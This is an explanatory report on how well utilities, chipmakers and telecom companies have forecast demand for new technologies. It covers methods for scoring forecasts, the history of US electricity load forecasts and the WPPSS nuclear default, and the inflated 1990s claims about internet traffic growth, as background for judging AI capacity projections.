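# How well industry capacity planners have forecast demand for new technologies, and how far to trust their AI projections

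## What do capacity planners forecast, and how can their forecasts be scored?

Capacity planning means deciding how much supply to build for demand that does not exist yet. Electric utilities plan power plants and transmission lines, telecom companies plan cables, base stations and radio spectrum, and chipmakers plan factories, which the industry calls fabs. All of them commit money years before the customers arrive, so they leave a written record of what they expected. Comparing that record with what happened shows how well they foresaw the growth of electricity, telephone and internet service, and computing. Utilities and chipmakers are now planning for artificial intelligence (AI), and their plans provide a view of its future from outside the companies that develop it.

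How far ahead a planner has to look depends on the lead time, which is the time between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it. US utilities look furthest ahead. In an integrated resource plan, a utility forecasts load, the electricity its customers draw, and chooses how to meet it over as much as two decades. Plants take less time than that to complete, but the wait has grown. *Queued Up* (2024), a yearly survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that the typical plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years from the request for a grid connection to commercial operation, up from three years in 2015 and less than two in 2008.

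How long chipmakers take to add capacity depends on which steps are counted. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that about 635 fabs built from 1990 to 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, excluding permitting. Semiconductor Digest cited 38 months for a US fab from permitting and design to the first wafers, and about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan. C.C. Wei, who heads the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he gave a total of five to seven years, including the development of a new manufacturing process. Telecom companies have no comparable single figure, because an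 operator can often add equipment to an existing site within months, while a new cable route or a new band of spectrum may take years.

Lead times would matter less if demand grew steadily. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, keeps improving and gains uses across most of the economy, and a planner cannot count the customers for a use that nobody has thought of. Mobile phones are a fair example. In *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, a paper from the International Telecommunication Union, Kelly (1996) recalled that operators first aimed cellular service at car drivers and travelling professionals, but by 1996 teenagers and grandmothers in Hong Kong carried the phones. Growth picked up a second time from early 1993, although forecasters had expected the usual S-shaped curve, in which growth speeds up once and then fades. The causes were digital networks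 in New Zealand, new competitors and lower tariffs in the Philippines, and a change in how shops sold handsets in Japan.

### Five kinds of number

Planners and their industries publish several kinds of figures that people call forecasts. In January 2026, on its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC predicted that the wider contract-chipmaking industry would grow 14% that year, guided for growth of close to 30% in its own revenue, and gave a capital budget of $52–56 billion. A reporter could call any of these TSMC's forecast for 2026, but each has to be scored against a different outcome.

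| Kind of number | What it is | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | A planner's own estimate of what customers will want | What customers used, on the same definition |
| Capacity plan | What a planner intends to build or spend | What the planner built, and when; separately, how much of it customers used |
| Market forecast | An estimate for a whole industry, usually from a trade body or consultant | The whole industry's total |
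| Orders or requests | What customers have asked for, often without a firm commitment | The share that ended in a purchase or a connection, and the delay |
| Investor guidance | A company's public estimate of its coming revenue or spending | The figure it later reported, for the same period and in the same currency |

Most of the work in scoring a demand forecast is making sure that the forecast and the outcome measure the same thing. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2016), in *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning*, compared the plans of twelve western US utilities with actual load up to 2014. They first had to deduct expected savings from energy efficiency, allow for line losses and work out which wholesale contracts each company had counted. Load can also mean either energy over a year or peak demand at one moment, and the same plan can overestimate one and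 underestimate the other. Sierra Pacific Power expected energy load to grow 1.4% a year and peak demand to grow 1.7%, but energy load shrank by 0.9% a year and peak demand grew 3.4%. Weather makes peak forecasts even harder to score because, as a correspondent in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Letters to the Editor* objected, utilities forecast for average temperatures and then report the peak that the actual weather produced.

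A capacity plan is weaker evidence of what a planner expects than it seems. Carvallo and colleagues found that the utilities' purchases of new capacity did not closely follow changes in load. Some of the new plants replaced ones that were retiring. Spending is even weaker evidence, because a budget can grow faster than the capacity it pays for. TSMC's finance chief said in January that a given monthly output of the company's newest chips costs substantially more to equip than the same output of the previous generation.

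Another mistake is to score a market forecast against one company's results. In 2025 the industry as TSMC defines it grew 16%, while TSMC's own revenue grew 35.9%, so a perfect forecast of industry growth would have looked far too low if scored against TSMC. It also matters who made the forecast, because consultants, unlike manufacturers, don't risk being left with an idle factory if they overestimate demand.

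Orders and requests are the furthest from a forecast. The longest record covers power plants applying to join the US grid, which are supply rather than demand, but it shows how often requested projects go unbuilt. According to PV Tech's *US grid connection backlog, dominated by solar, grows to 2.6TW in 2023*, only 19% of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018, and 14% of the capacity, were operating by the end of 2023. A forecast based on the total capacity requested would have been about seven times too high, though a few of the remaining projects may still be built. Approval doesn't guarantee prompt construction either. NYISO's *What's Delaying the Completion of Energy Projects in New York?* (2026) counted more than 100 clean-energy projects that had cleared the state grid operator's process since 2019, of which 14 were in active construction. Planners also can't safely apply old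 completion rates to new requests, because the rules for applying change. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) linked historic withdrawal rates to reforms of the process, and Martucci's *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (2026) described special tariffs that would weed out speculative requests from data centers. A planner's own estimate of how many requests will turn into load can be scored, because it is a demand forecast.

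Guidance to investors is the easiest of the five to check, but its date is easily forgotten. TSMC's guidance for 2026 rose from "close to 30%" to "slightly above 40%" by July, when half the year was over. The later figure is bound to be more accurate, but it came too late for anyone deciding in January what to build. Each forecast therefore needs its date and horizon attached, and where a company has revised a figure several times, only the early versions test foresight.

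### Ratios, logs and benchmarks

The simplest score is the forecast ratio, the forecast divided by the outcome. Above 1 is an over-forecast and below 1 an under-forecast. (Some of the literature turns the fraction over: in *Backtesting forecast accuracy* (2015) a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.)

Most businesses use percentage errors instead, and for judging the direction of errors these are a poor tool. Suppose the outcome is 100. A forecast of 200 and a forecast of 50 are each wrong by a factor of two, yet the percentage errors are 100% and 50%. A forecast of a positive quantity that is too low can never miss by more than 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, showed that choosing the method with the smallest average percentage error therefore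 favours methods that predict too little. The remedy is the log error, the natural logarithm of the forecast ratio:

log error = ln(forecast ÷ outcome)

Twice too high now scores +0.69 and twice too low −0.69.

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction across many forecasts, regardless of the size of the errors. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors* recommends measuring bias with the median log error and measuring accuracy separately. If a planner forecasts double the actual demand one year and half the actual demand the next, the forecasts are unbiased but nearly useless. A planner who always comes in 10% high is biased, but anyone who knows this can correct for it.

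Small errors in growth become large errors in level. If a planner forecasts growth of 7% a year and demand grows 2.5%, then after ten years:

- forecast: 1.07¹⁰ = 1.97 times the starting level
- outcome: 1.025¹⁰ = 1.28 times the starting level
- forecast ratio: 1.97 ÷ 1.28 = 1.54, an over-forecast of 54%
- log error: 0.43, or 0.043 for each year of the forecast

Over twenty years, the same error gives a ratio of 2.36. Dividing the log error by the number of years allows a rough comparison between short and long forecasts, but they are still not equally hard to make. A forecast can also be too low for one year and too high for a later one. A United Nations electricity forecast from the 1950s was 7% too low for 1975 and almost 49% too high for 2000, although its assumed growth rate for the last quarter of the century was off by less than two percentage points (BNN Bloomberg, 2021).

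Two reasonable scores can rank planners differently on the same data. Carvallo and colleagues compared each utility's forecast and actual growth rates, and also added up its yearly errors as a share of its total load. Of the twelve utilities, Public Service Company of New Mexico had the widest gap in growth, 3.6 percentage points, but its summed error was a middling 7%. Portland General Electric had a smaller growth gap but the worst summed error, 19%. The rankings can differ because a growth rate depends only on the first and last years, while the summed error also includes the years between and any error in the starting level.

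These scores can't show whether a miss was excusable without a naive benchmark, which is a forecast from a simple rule such as "no change" or "the recent growth rate continues". *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes the usual calculation, which divides the forecaster's error by the benchmark's error. If the absolute value of the result is below 1, the forecaster beat the rule. Simple rules can be hard to beat. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) cites work by Schnaars on 98 series of consumer-product sales, in which the naive forecast did as well as any of five other ways of extrapolating five years ahead. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, tested US electricity projections in a similar way to judge whether the forecasters should have seen the slowdown after the early 1970s.

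How well a planner scores can depend on which rule the forecast is compared with. In the example above, a "no change" forecast would have had a log error of −0.25, so the planner's error of +0.43 was 1.7 times as large. But if demand had been growing at 7% before the forecast, the "recent growth continues" rule would have given 7% again, and the planner would have tied with it. Rules also become unreliable over long periods. Kelly put the growth of cellular subscribers at 48.8% a year between 1991 and 1995, when the world total reached just under 80 million. Another twenty years of growth at that rate would give more than 200 billion subscribers. It seems safest to choose the rules before looking at the outcomes, and to report results for more than one.

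### Hidden demand, feedback and selective memory

When supply is short, the sales figures that everyone records are the wrong outcome for scoring a demand forecast, because they show only what customers managed to buy. Suppose a planner forecasts 120 units, customers want 150 and factories can make only 100. The ratio of forecast to sales is 1.2, an over-forecast, but the ratio of forecast to demand is 0.8, an under-forecast. This problem affects AI chips now, since TSMC reported in April 2026 that demand was still rising and that it expected supply to stay very tight. It has also affected earlier technologies. Kelly noted that a lack of network capacity and spectrum had held back the number of mobile subscribers in Hong Kong, and that part of the later surge was pent-up demand.

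TSMC's management has said that its pricing will be "strategic, not opportunistic", so presumably prices don't rise enough to end the shortage and some customers who would pay the going price go without. Waiting times and unfilled orders give some idea of how many, but they can overstate demand because a shortage encourages double ordering, in which a buyer places the same order with several suppliers and keeps only one. Wei told investors in January that he had spent three or four months questioning cloud companies, his customers' customers, to make sure the demand was real.

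The shortage can also be in another industry. The same cloud companies told Wei that their bottleneck was chips, not electricity. If so, a utility could see less data-center load than it forecast because a chip factory in Taiwan had no spare capacity.

Even during a shortage, sales are a lower bound on demand, so a forecast below sales was too low. A forecast above sales can't be scored until supply catches up. Counting it as too high before then would bias the record against the planners who forecast the most demand.

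Planners' forecasts can affect demand because planners act on them. A utility that expects high growth builds plants and recovers the cost through its rates, which may discourage the use it forecast. About half the utilities that Carvallo and colleagues studied reported how strongly customers respond to price, and four of them put the figure between −0.10 and −0.20, meaning that a 10% price rise cuts consumption by 1–2%. The effect of one rise is small, but it adds up over a decade of rises. *NERC summary load forecasts*, National Economic Research Associates' review of US forecasts from 1974 to 1983, gave lasting high prices, or a failure to see how much customers would react to them, as one possible reason that the industry had been too optimistic. Building can also increase demand when it brings prices down. In the Philippines, where five mobile operators were competing on price, the number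 of subscribers more than doubled during 1995. A low forecast can also turn out to be right because the company builds little capacity and sells all of it. When supply is short, a ratio close to 1 may therefore show only that the company built what it had planned.

Spectacular errors get retold for decades, while a load forecast that came within 3% is forgotten. Forecasters also have a reason to keep quiet about their errors, since "no one likes to admit to being wrong", as Kelly wrote, and tables that compare forecasts with outcomes are rare. His own table is useful, but a collection titled "Getting it wrong" can't show how often forecasters got it right. Carvallo and colleagues instead took the twelve largest utilities in the western grid, excluding California's three big investor-owned companies, picked an early plan from each, and counted every result. Studies of that kind deserve more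 weight than anecdotes in judging which way planners err.

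## How well did electric utilities forecast demand, from electrification to 2020?

Electric utilities have the longest record of any capacity planners. US generation grew from 6 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 1902 to 61 billion in 1922 and 180 billion in 1940, according to *Forecasting Future Electric Power Requirements* (1960), a paper by the American Public Power Association, the trade body for publicly owned utilities. But few utilities left numerical forecasts from before the 1930s, so the evidence of their foresight for that period is mostly their opinions about who would want electricity.

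### Doubts about farms

By 1915 engineers could transmit power 100 miles, which put most US farms within reach of a generating station. But for the next twenty years most people in the industry doubted that rural service would pay its way, according to the Rural Electrification Administration's *Rural Lines-USA* (1966). In 1935, the year the federal government set up the agency to lend money for rural lines, a utility industry committee reported that "very few farms requiring electricity for major farm purposes" were without it. At the time, 89% of US farms had no service from a central power station. By the mid-1960s fewer than 2% of farms lacked electricity.

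The committee's statement is hard to turn into a forecast ratio because "major farm purposes" presumably excludes lamps and irons. Companies seem to have thought of farms as homes rather than businesses. Cooke (1935) complained in *Electrifying the Countryside* that they saw the farmer as "a small domestic consumer" and not as a potential buyer of power. They already had reason to think otherwise from a test near Red Wing, Minnesota, in which ten farmhouses received nearly every electrical appliance then in existence. The farmers' operating costs fell as their electricity bills rose.

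Cooke was the first head of the REA, so neither he nor the agency is a neutral source. In *Powering American Farms*, Hirsh argues that company managers changed their minds in the 1920s and early 1930s, after engineers at land-grant universities had demonstrated profitable uses of electricity on farms. He also notes that private companies connected more farms than the REA did until 1950. The companies' position in 1935 was more careful than the committee's phrase suggests. According to the Richmond Fed, they told the government that farmers would not use enough electricity to sustain the service unless someone helped finance wiring and appliances.

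Congress authorized loans for both in 1936. *Meet Mr. Kilowatt*, in Technology's Stories, describes how the REA then worked to increase consumption, which its officials called "load building". The utilities may therefore have been right about demand on the terms they had in mind, but they were wrong to treat those terms as fixed. Cooke's engineers had calculated in 1933 that rural lines could cost $300 to $1,500 a mile less than the companies claimed, and cheap credit accounted for much of the remaining change in terms.

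### Too low until 1960

The Federal Power Commission (FPC), then the federal regulator, published the only regular official forecasts. In 1935 it estimated that the country would need a little over 85 billion kWh once industry had recovered from the Depression. Utilities generated more than 95 billion kWh that year, so the forecast ratio (forecast divided by actual) was at most about 0.9. The highest of many long-range estimates for 1960 made just before the Korean War was 657 billion kWh, and utilities passed it a year early, generating 716 billion kWh in 1959.

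The American Public Power Association collected these examples and concluded that US forecasters were habitually too cautious. It wanted utilities to cut their rates and expand, so it had a reason to look for low forecasts, and it did not attempt a complete count. One of its examples also makes the error sound larger than it was. The FPC had criticized the utilities in 1940 because the increase in demand between September and December was 22% larger than they had predicted. Their forecast of total demand was less than 2% too low, although they were forecasting only three months ahead.

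The FPC's revisions are better evidence of bias. It published long-range forecasts in 1954, 1956, 1958 and 1959, each higher than the one before, and over four years it raised its figure for 1975 by about 23%. Part of the reason was that the commission had reasoned in 1954 that no part of the economy could keep growing faster than the whole indefinitely, but electricity use had been doing that for decades.

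### The doubling rule

Most utilities relied on a simpler rule. Planners came to assume that demand would double every decade, which means growing about 7% a year. American Public Power Association figures show how well this rule would have worked earlier. US generation multiplied by 4.1 between 1902 and 1912, by 2.5 in the next ten years, by 1.6 in the ten years to 1932, by 2.3 to 1942 and by 2.0 to 1952. After the first decade, the rule would have been about right on average, but much too high for the decade to 1932, which included the start of the Depression. It was too low for the 1950s, when sales grew by an average of 9.86% a year, according to *Demand Growth and the New Normal* (Faruqui and Shultz, 2012).

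Extrapolation worked because the conditions behind it barely changed. Nakamura (1983), in *Electric Load Forecasting*, wrote that straight-line projections had worked well enough when prices and growth were steady. Families were forming quickly, and manufacturers kept bringing out new appliances. Utilities also helped make their forecasts come true. Leland Olds, a former chairman of the Federal Power Commission (FPC), advised power officials to choose a sales goal, find the rate that would achieve it, and use better technology to bring costs down to that rate. In 1959 an FPC spokesman told Congress that the industry's forecasts looked like sales goals, though he conceded that demand had generally been higher than anyone's estimate.

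Fast growth also kept the cost of overestimating demand low. As RMI's *The Billion-Dollar Costs of Forecasting Electricity Demand* explains, a utility that overestimated demand in those years had only built its plant a little early. Demand catches up with a 10% surplus in about a year and a half at 7% growth, but takes nearly ten years at 1%. Utilities had therefore never faced a serious penalty for forecasting too high with the methods that looked accurate in the 1950s and 1960s.

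Three forecasts from 1960 differed on whether the postwar growth rate would continue. The Federal Power Commission expected growth to slow from 7% a year in the early 1960s to 4% in the late 1970s. The trade journal Electrical World also expected a slowdown, but from a higher rate. The American Public Power Association had shown that past forecasts were always too low, and thought it reasonable to project the full postwar rate of 9.0–9.5% a year to 1980.

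We can score the forecasts approximately by working back from 1990 demand. Hudson's 1993 study at NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory, was *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*. It lists 1990 demand at 2,667 to 2,887 billion kWh, depending on the definition. NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* puts growth in the 1980s at about half the 6% a year that forecasters had expected. If demand grew 2% to 3% a year, it was roughly 2,000 to 2,400 billion kWh in 1980.

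| Forecaster in 1960 | Assumed growth | Forecast for 1980, billion kWh | Approximate forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Commission | 7% a year, slowing to 4% | 2,084 | 0.9–1.05 |
| Electrical World | 8.5% a year, slowing to 5.75% | 3,184 | 1.3–1.6 |
| American Public Power Association | 9.0–9.5% a year throughout | about 4,600 | 1.9–2.3 |

The FPC, which had the worst reputation for caution, forecast best, but it would be generous to credit it with foreseeing the 1970s. Its principle that electricity could not outgrow the economy forever had no date attached and had already made its forecasts wrong for twenty years. The association had found a real bias in past forecasts but corrected for it just before the bias changed direction. Officials remained optimistic for a few more years. President Lyndon Johnson wrote of "a doubling or tripling" of requirements by 1980 in his *Letter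 to the Chairman, Federal Power Commission* (1964), published by The American Presidency Project. The doubling rule implied a tripling over those sixteen years, but the outcome was closer to a doubling.

The United Nations made a similar forecast for the whole world in the 1950s. According to Bloomberg News' *Over-Estimating the Short Term and Under-Estimating the Long Term* (2021), global electricity demand was about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 1952, and the UN projected 5,000 TWh for 1975 and 19,000 for 2000. The first projection proved 7% too low and the second almost 49% too high. Like the FPC, the UN expected growth to slow. Its forecast in effect followed the doubling rule up to 1975 and then assumed growth of about 5.5% a year. Actual growth after 1975 was about 3.5%, so the slowdown was more than twice as large as the UN expected. The forecast was still much more accurate for 2000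 than the doubling rule alone, which would have given nearly 28,000 TWh, more than twice the actual demand.

Sources disagree about how soon planners could have noticed the change. It is usually dated to the Arab oil embargo of 1973, but Nakamura wrote that extrapolation had already become inadequate for many purposes when inflation took hold in the late 1960s, and that some people in the industry were by then working on methods that related demand to price. Those methods took time to spread. In 1979, NRRI's *Load Forecasting Capacity Planning*, a guide from a research institute serving state regulators, was still explaining why planners could no longer assume constant growth.

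### The NERC fan

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which utilities had formed after the blackouts of 1965, published a forecast every year from 1974 that combined its members' projections. Each forecast was lower than the last. Analysts called the chart of these forecasts a "fan" because the successive lines spread apart. According to NREL, the demand growth forecast for the following ten years fell from 5.7% a year in 1977 to 4.7% in 1979, 3.4% in 1981, 2.5% in 1984 and 2.0% in 1988.

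Growth of 5.7% a year would have raised demand by 74% over ten years. At the 2–3% a year assumed above, demand would have risen by 22–34%, so the 1977 forecast was about 30–40% too high by its final year. NREL attributed this partly to a recession, which meant fewer new houses and less industrial expansion than utilities had expected. It also cited continued conservation efforts that had begun with the oil crisis, government efficiency standards for appliances, factories that started to generate their own power, and utilities paying customers to save electricity.

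Economists have also examined whether the forecasters should have known better. In a 1985 analysis that Carvallo and colleagues review, Nelson and Peck found that NERC's forecasts from the 1970s were systematically too high. In 1989, Nelson and colleagues used simple models built with well-established techniques as benchmarks. They described their answers as partial, and much of their advice was about how to deal with uncertainty. They recommended decision analysis, in which a planner, before choosing a plan, compares how each option would turn out under several levels of demand.

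Besides price effects, National Economic Research Associates pointed to the economic slowdown, which few people in any industry anticipated. It was also hard to foresee in 1974 that high electricity prices would last. Utilities had less excuse if they underestimated how strongly customers respond to price, since some of their own staff were already studying that response.

By the late 1970s, forecasters also had their own past revisions as evidence. If a planner uses all the available information, the next revision should be about as likely to go up as down. But NERC's members cut their forecast every year for more than a decade. In 1977 or 1979, anyone who had looked at the previous few cuts and taken off another percentage point would have come closer to the outcome. The same adjustment would have failed in the mid-1980s.

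### Five nuclear plants in Washington State

Resources for the Future's *Beleaguered Electric Utilities* described the result in the early 1980s as an "abnormal surplus in plant investment", whose costs utilities were struggling to recover from their customers. The best-known example is the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), a consortium of public utilities. Its story begins with a plan proposed in October 1968 by the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River dams, and its customers. According to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body, they planned to build 20 nuclear plants, two coal plants and 20,000 megawatts (MW) of new hydropower by 1990, for $15 billion.

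The forecasts behind this program were crude. Planners extended the growth of the previous two or three years and assumed that electricity was so cheap in the region that customers wouldn't use less if rates rose. The process was also partly circular. Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities that had no forecasters, and the utilities passed these on to a regional committee, which added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville. The apparent agreement among dozens of utilities therefore came partly from Bonneville's own forecasts.

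The committee's forecasts were too high by as much as 600 to 1,600 MW a year, the output of between half and one and a half nuclear plants. In June 1976 Bonneville formally warned its customers that it might be unable to meet their growing demand by the mid-1980s. Eighty-eight utilities signed up for Projects 4 and 5, the last two of five nuclear plants that WPPSS set out to build, although utilities elsewhere had by then cancelled 26 proposed reactors. According to Financial History, the bond sale documents consistently overstated regional demand and understated construction costs.

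The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) opened only one of its five planned plants. It cancelled Projects 4 and 5 in 1982 and stopped work on two of the others. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default up to that time, after the state's supreme court ruled that some of the utilities had no legal authority to repay the investors. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* reports that bondholders eventually got back about 10 cents on the dollar. WPPSS told its members in 1985 that ratepayers had already invested nearly $5 billion in the two mothballed plants. Public Utilities Fortnightly reported that the board gave up on both in 1994, when they were about 70% complete and customers still owed roughly $350 million a year for another 24 years. Those payments total roughly $8.4 billion before discounting.

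The forecasts were not the only cause of this. Construction costs rose about sixfold, and the court's ruling shifted the loss from utilities to bondholders. But the expected shortage was the main argument for signing up to the last two plants, and a better forecast would have removed that argument.

Planners in the region then changed their approach, and from 1983 the Northwest Power and Conservation Council published five forecasts at a time, from low to high. The council checked these forecasts in the mid-1990s in *Economic and Demand Forecasts*, a draft appendix to its fourth plan. Actual sales in 1994 fell between the medium-low and medium-high cases in every plan except the 1986 one, which had been too low. The council also reported that its models, when given the actual figures for economic activity and fuel prices, reproduced demand from 1981 to 1994 with an average error of 0.01%.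 Some of that accuracy must come from fitting the models to the same history, but the result still suggests that the hard part of forecasting demand was predicting the economy.

### Too low again in the 1990s

NERC's forecasts of demand growth kept falling after they reached the right level. They dropped past 3% a year in 1982 and settled near 2% by 1988, while demand kept growing faster. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (2004) compared ten-year forecasts of summer peak demand since 1983 with the outcomes, where ten years had passed. Every forecast was too low, and so were all the five-year forecasts, which gave more periods to compare.

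A letter in Public Utilities Fortnightly rejected this conclusion. Besides the objection about weather, it argued that the forecasts and the outcomes covered different loads. Some large customers pay lower rates for agreeing to cut their use when power is short. Forecasters deduct this load, but in most years capacity is sufficient and these customers don't have to cut back, so the recorded peak includes it.

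The point about definitions seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it is valid and a careful study would correct for it. Weather varies from year to year, so it should have made some forecasts too high. If forecasters make the same deduction at the start and end of a period, it affects the level of demand much more than its growth. NERC had already conceded in Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand* (2000) that it had substantially underestimated demand, and it said it was changing its methods. Over the previous ten years, demand had grown about 3% a year in the eastern grid, 2.4% in the western grid and 3.2% in Texas. NERC blamed a strong economy and extreme weather at peak times.

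NERC put an 80% probability on peak demand growing between 0.7% and 2.9% a year from 1991 to 2001. Hudson doubted at the time that anyone could be so confident, since a decade earlier NERC had forecast growth of 4.0% a year, which implied demand in 2000 well above the new range for that year. Actual growth in the 1990s was near the top of the range or above it, depending on the region.

Hudson also noticed that when demand exceeded the forecast after 1987, utilities raised the next one by little more than the latest year's miss. Utilities had reason to prefer low forecasts, according to Hudson, because predicting slow growth spared them pressure from regulators to commit to large plants that might turn out like those in Washington State.

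NERC made its admission just before forecasts went from too low to too high. In the same assessment, it forecast growth of 1.9% a year for the next ten years, and some independent power producers expected 3% or more a year for the next three to five. Faruqui and Shultz put the actual growth of US electricity sales in that decade at 0.85% a year, so NERC's forecast was about 11% too high by 2010. The producers, who were investing their own money, did worse. Companies had announced plans for more than 190,000 MW of new plants by 2004, while NERC expected demand to increase by 60,500 MW.

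A second, flatter fan followed. NERC's forecast for growth in summer peak demand fell from 1.79% a year in 2002 to 1.23% in 2011.

### Twelve western utilities, 2003 to 2014

NERC's totals can hide errors that cancel out between companies. A study by Carvallo and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory avoids this problem by examining twelve utilities individually. Together they served about a third of customers in the western grid. Their plans date from 2003 to 2007, so each could be compared with seven to eleven years of outcomes. The researchers chose plans filed after the California electricity crisis of 2000–2001, hoping to avoid the upheaval of deregulation.

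Energy use grew more slowly than forecast at every utility except NorthWestern Energy, which had expected 0.6% a year and saw 1.2%. The forecasts ranged from 0.6% to 2.6% a year, and actual growth averaged about zero. The median gap between forecast and actual growth was nearly two percentage points a year. Forecasts of peak demand were less consistently high. Of the eleven utilities that published one, eight forecast too high, PacifiCorp was right to a tenth of a percentage point, and Los Angeles and Sierra Pacific forecast too low.

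The errors in total volume were smaller. Across all twelve utilities over the whole period, forecast energy exceeded actual energy by about 7.5%, although Portland General Electric and Avista each overshot by more than 15%. At ten of the twelve, a forecast of no growth would have come closer to the actual growth rate than the utility's own forecast did. Nobody would have forecast zero growth in 2005, after decades of rising load, so this result reflects how much conditions changed rather than incompetence.

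The recession that began in December 2007 is the obvious explanation for the errors. Before it, demand at several utilities, including PacifiCorp and Los Angeles, was higher than forecast. *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018), the journal version of the study, names overestimates of economic growth as a key reason for the errors. It also treats the recession as a useful stress test, since a twenty-year plan will almost certainly include one.

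If the recession were the whole explanation, however, forecasts made after it should have been better. Mostly they weren't.

| Utility | Period forecast | Forecast growth a year | Actual growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avista | 2006–2014 | 2.35% | −0.07% |
| Avista | 2011–2014 | 1.62% | −1.11% |
| Idaho Power | 2006–2014 | 1.79% | −0.06% |
| Idaho Power | 2012–2014 | 2.12% | −0.35% |
| Portland General Electric | 2007–2014 | 1.78% | 0.23% |
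| Portland General Electric | 2012–2014 | 2.30% | −0.18% |

The later periods are short, and one warm winter can change a two-year growth rate, so the exact figures matter less than their direction. Avista's planning documents show how the errors persisted. In both 2009 and 2011, the company expected the recession to end by 2011. It did not report until 2015 that jobs and population in its area had begun to recover. Many utilities bought their economic forecasts from the same few consultants, who expected a normal rebound, so a single mistake about the economy spread through plans that looked independent.

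Faruqui and Shultz disagreed that the economy was the main cause. They pointed out that growth in US electricity sales had been slowing since the 1950s, and they listed efficiency standards, utilities' own savings programs, rooftop solar and cheap natural gas as other reasons. They also said forecasters still overestimated demand after putting actual economic growth into their models. This would be decisive evidence, but they gave no figures for it. Carvallo and colleagues found that utilities which mentioned savings programs treated them as much less important than the economy, but the utilities published too little detail for anyone to rerun their models and check. Most likely, the recession caused the initial drop and more efficient use of electricity prevented the expected rebound.

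Better models would probably have helped only a little. Utilities with more complex models had somewhat smaller errors, and those with many industrial customers had larger ones. Factories tend to tell their utility when they plan to move in or expand, but seldom when they plan to shrink or close, so planners who add up what customers tell them will usually forecast too much demand.

The ranges around the forecasts were also too narrow. Nine utilities published a low case for energy, and at seven of them actual growth averaged less than the low case. Hardly any had planned what to do if that happened. One exception was PacifiCorp, which Utah's regulator required to state in advance how it would change its purchases if load or other factors differed from the plan.

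Together, the twelve utilities added about as much capacity as they had planned, even though load grew far less than they had expected. Plant closures account for about 2,500 MW of the difference, but the study doesn't clearly show whether the utilities were left with many unwanted plants, as in the 1970s. The utilities' high-demand and low-demand cases don't seem to have influenced their purchases either. Carvallo and colleagues concluded that accurate load forecasts may matter less to what utilities build than most people believe, and that other factors drive procurement.

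Planners across the country also overestimated demand through the rest of the decade. RMI, which campaigns for smaller and cleaner sources of power, calculated in 2017 that for at least the previous ten years planners had overestimated demand by an average of one percentage point for each year of the forecast. By then US generating capacity exceeded the required reserves by 30%. A consultant at Navigant told Utility Dive in 2018 that utilities had "been predicting load growth and seeing flat load growths" for several years. With demand flat, a surplus that would have disappeared within two years in the 1960s could last as long as the plants.

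## How wrong were telecom companies about internet traffic?

In the late 1990s, telecom companies were building internet backbones, the long-distance fiber-optic routes that carry traffic between cities and across oceans. Traffic on these routes was doubling about once a year, faster than in any other communications service, but many people in the industry believed it was doubling every three or four months, and executives and officials kept repeating this claim. A forecast based on it would have been about 250 times too high after three years. By comparison, the forecast that US utilities published through NERC in 1977 was about 30–40% too high after ten years. Most of the evidence against the claim about internet traffic comes from Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied the question at AT&T's research laboratory and later at the University of Minnesota.

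### Where the 100-day claim came from

The best-known version of the claim was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. It came from UUNET, one of the largest backbone operators, which became part of the telephone company WorldCom at the end of 1996. Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced the first formal mention to a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, a software company. The white paper quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, who expected demand to "far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future".

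The US Commerce Department repeated the figure in an April 1998 report on the digital economy. Page 8 of the report attributed the estimate to UUNET and cited Inktomi's paper, as Odlyzko (2010) pointed out in *off-topic*, a series of emails to network engineers. But people quoted another sentence in the report, which simply stated that traffic had been doubling every 100 days. "This one-liner stuck", wrote Curt (1998) a month later in *Internet Info for Real People*, a local newspaper column. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repeated the figure too. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both agencies, so their agreement was not independent evidence for the figure. The same was true of agreement among the small northwestern utilities, whose forecasts all came from Bonneville.

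The claim then reached investors. When James Crowe, the head of Level 3 Communications, presented the company's results for the third quarter of 2000, he told analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, Crowe cited this as proof that the supply of fiber in the United States could not meet demand within the next few years. Level 3 was building its own fiber network, so a shortage would have been very profitable for it. Keith Mitchell, who chaired the London Internet Exchange, also said in March 2000 that its traffic doubled about every hundred days. In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko checked this against the exchange's published statistics and found that doubling had taken roughly 180 to 230 days.

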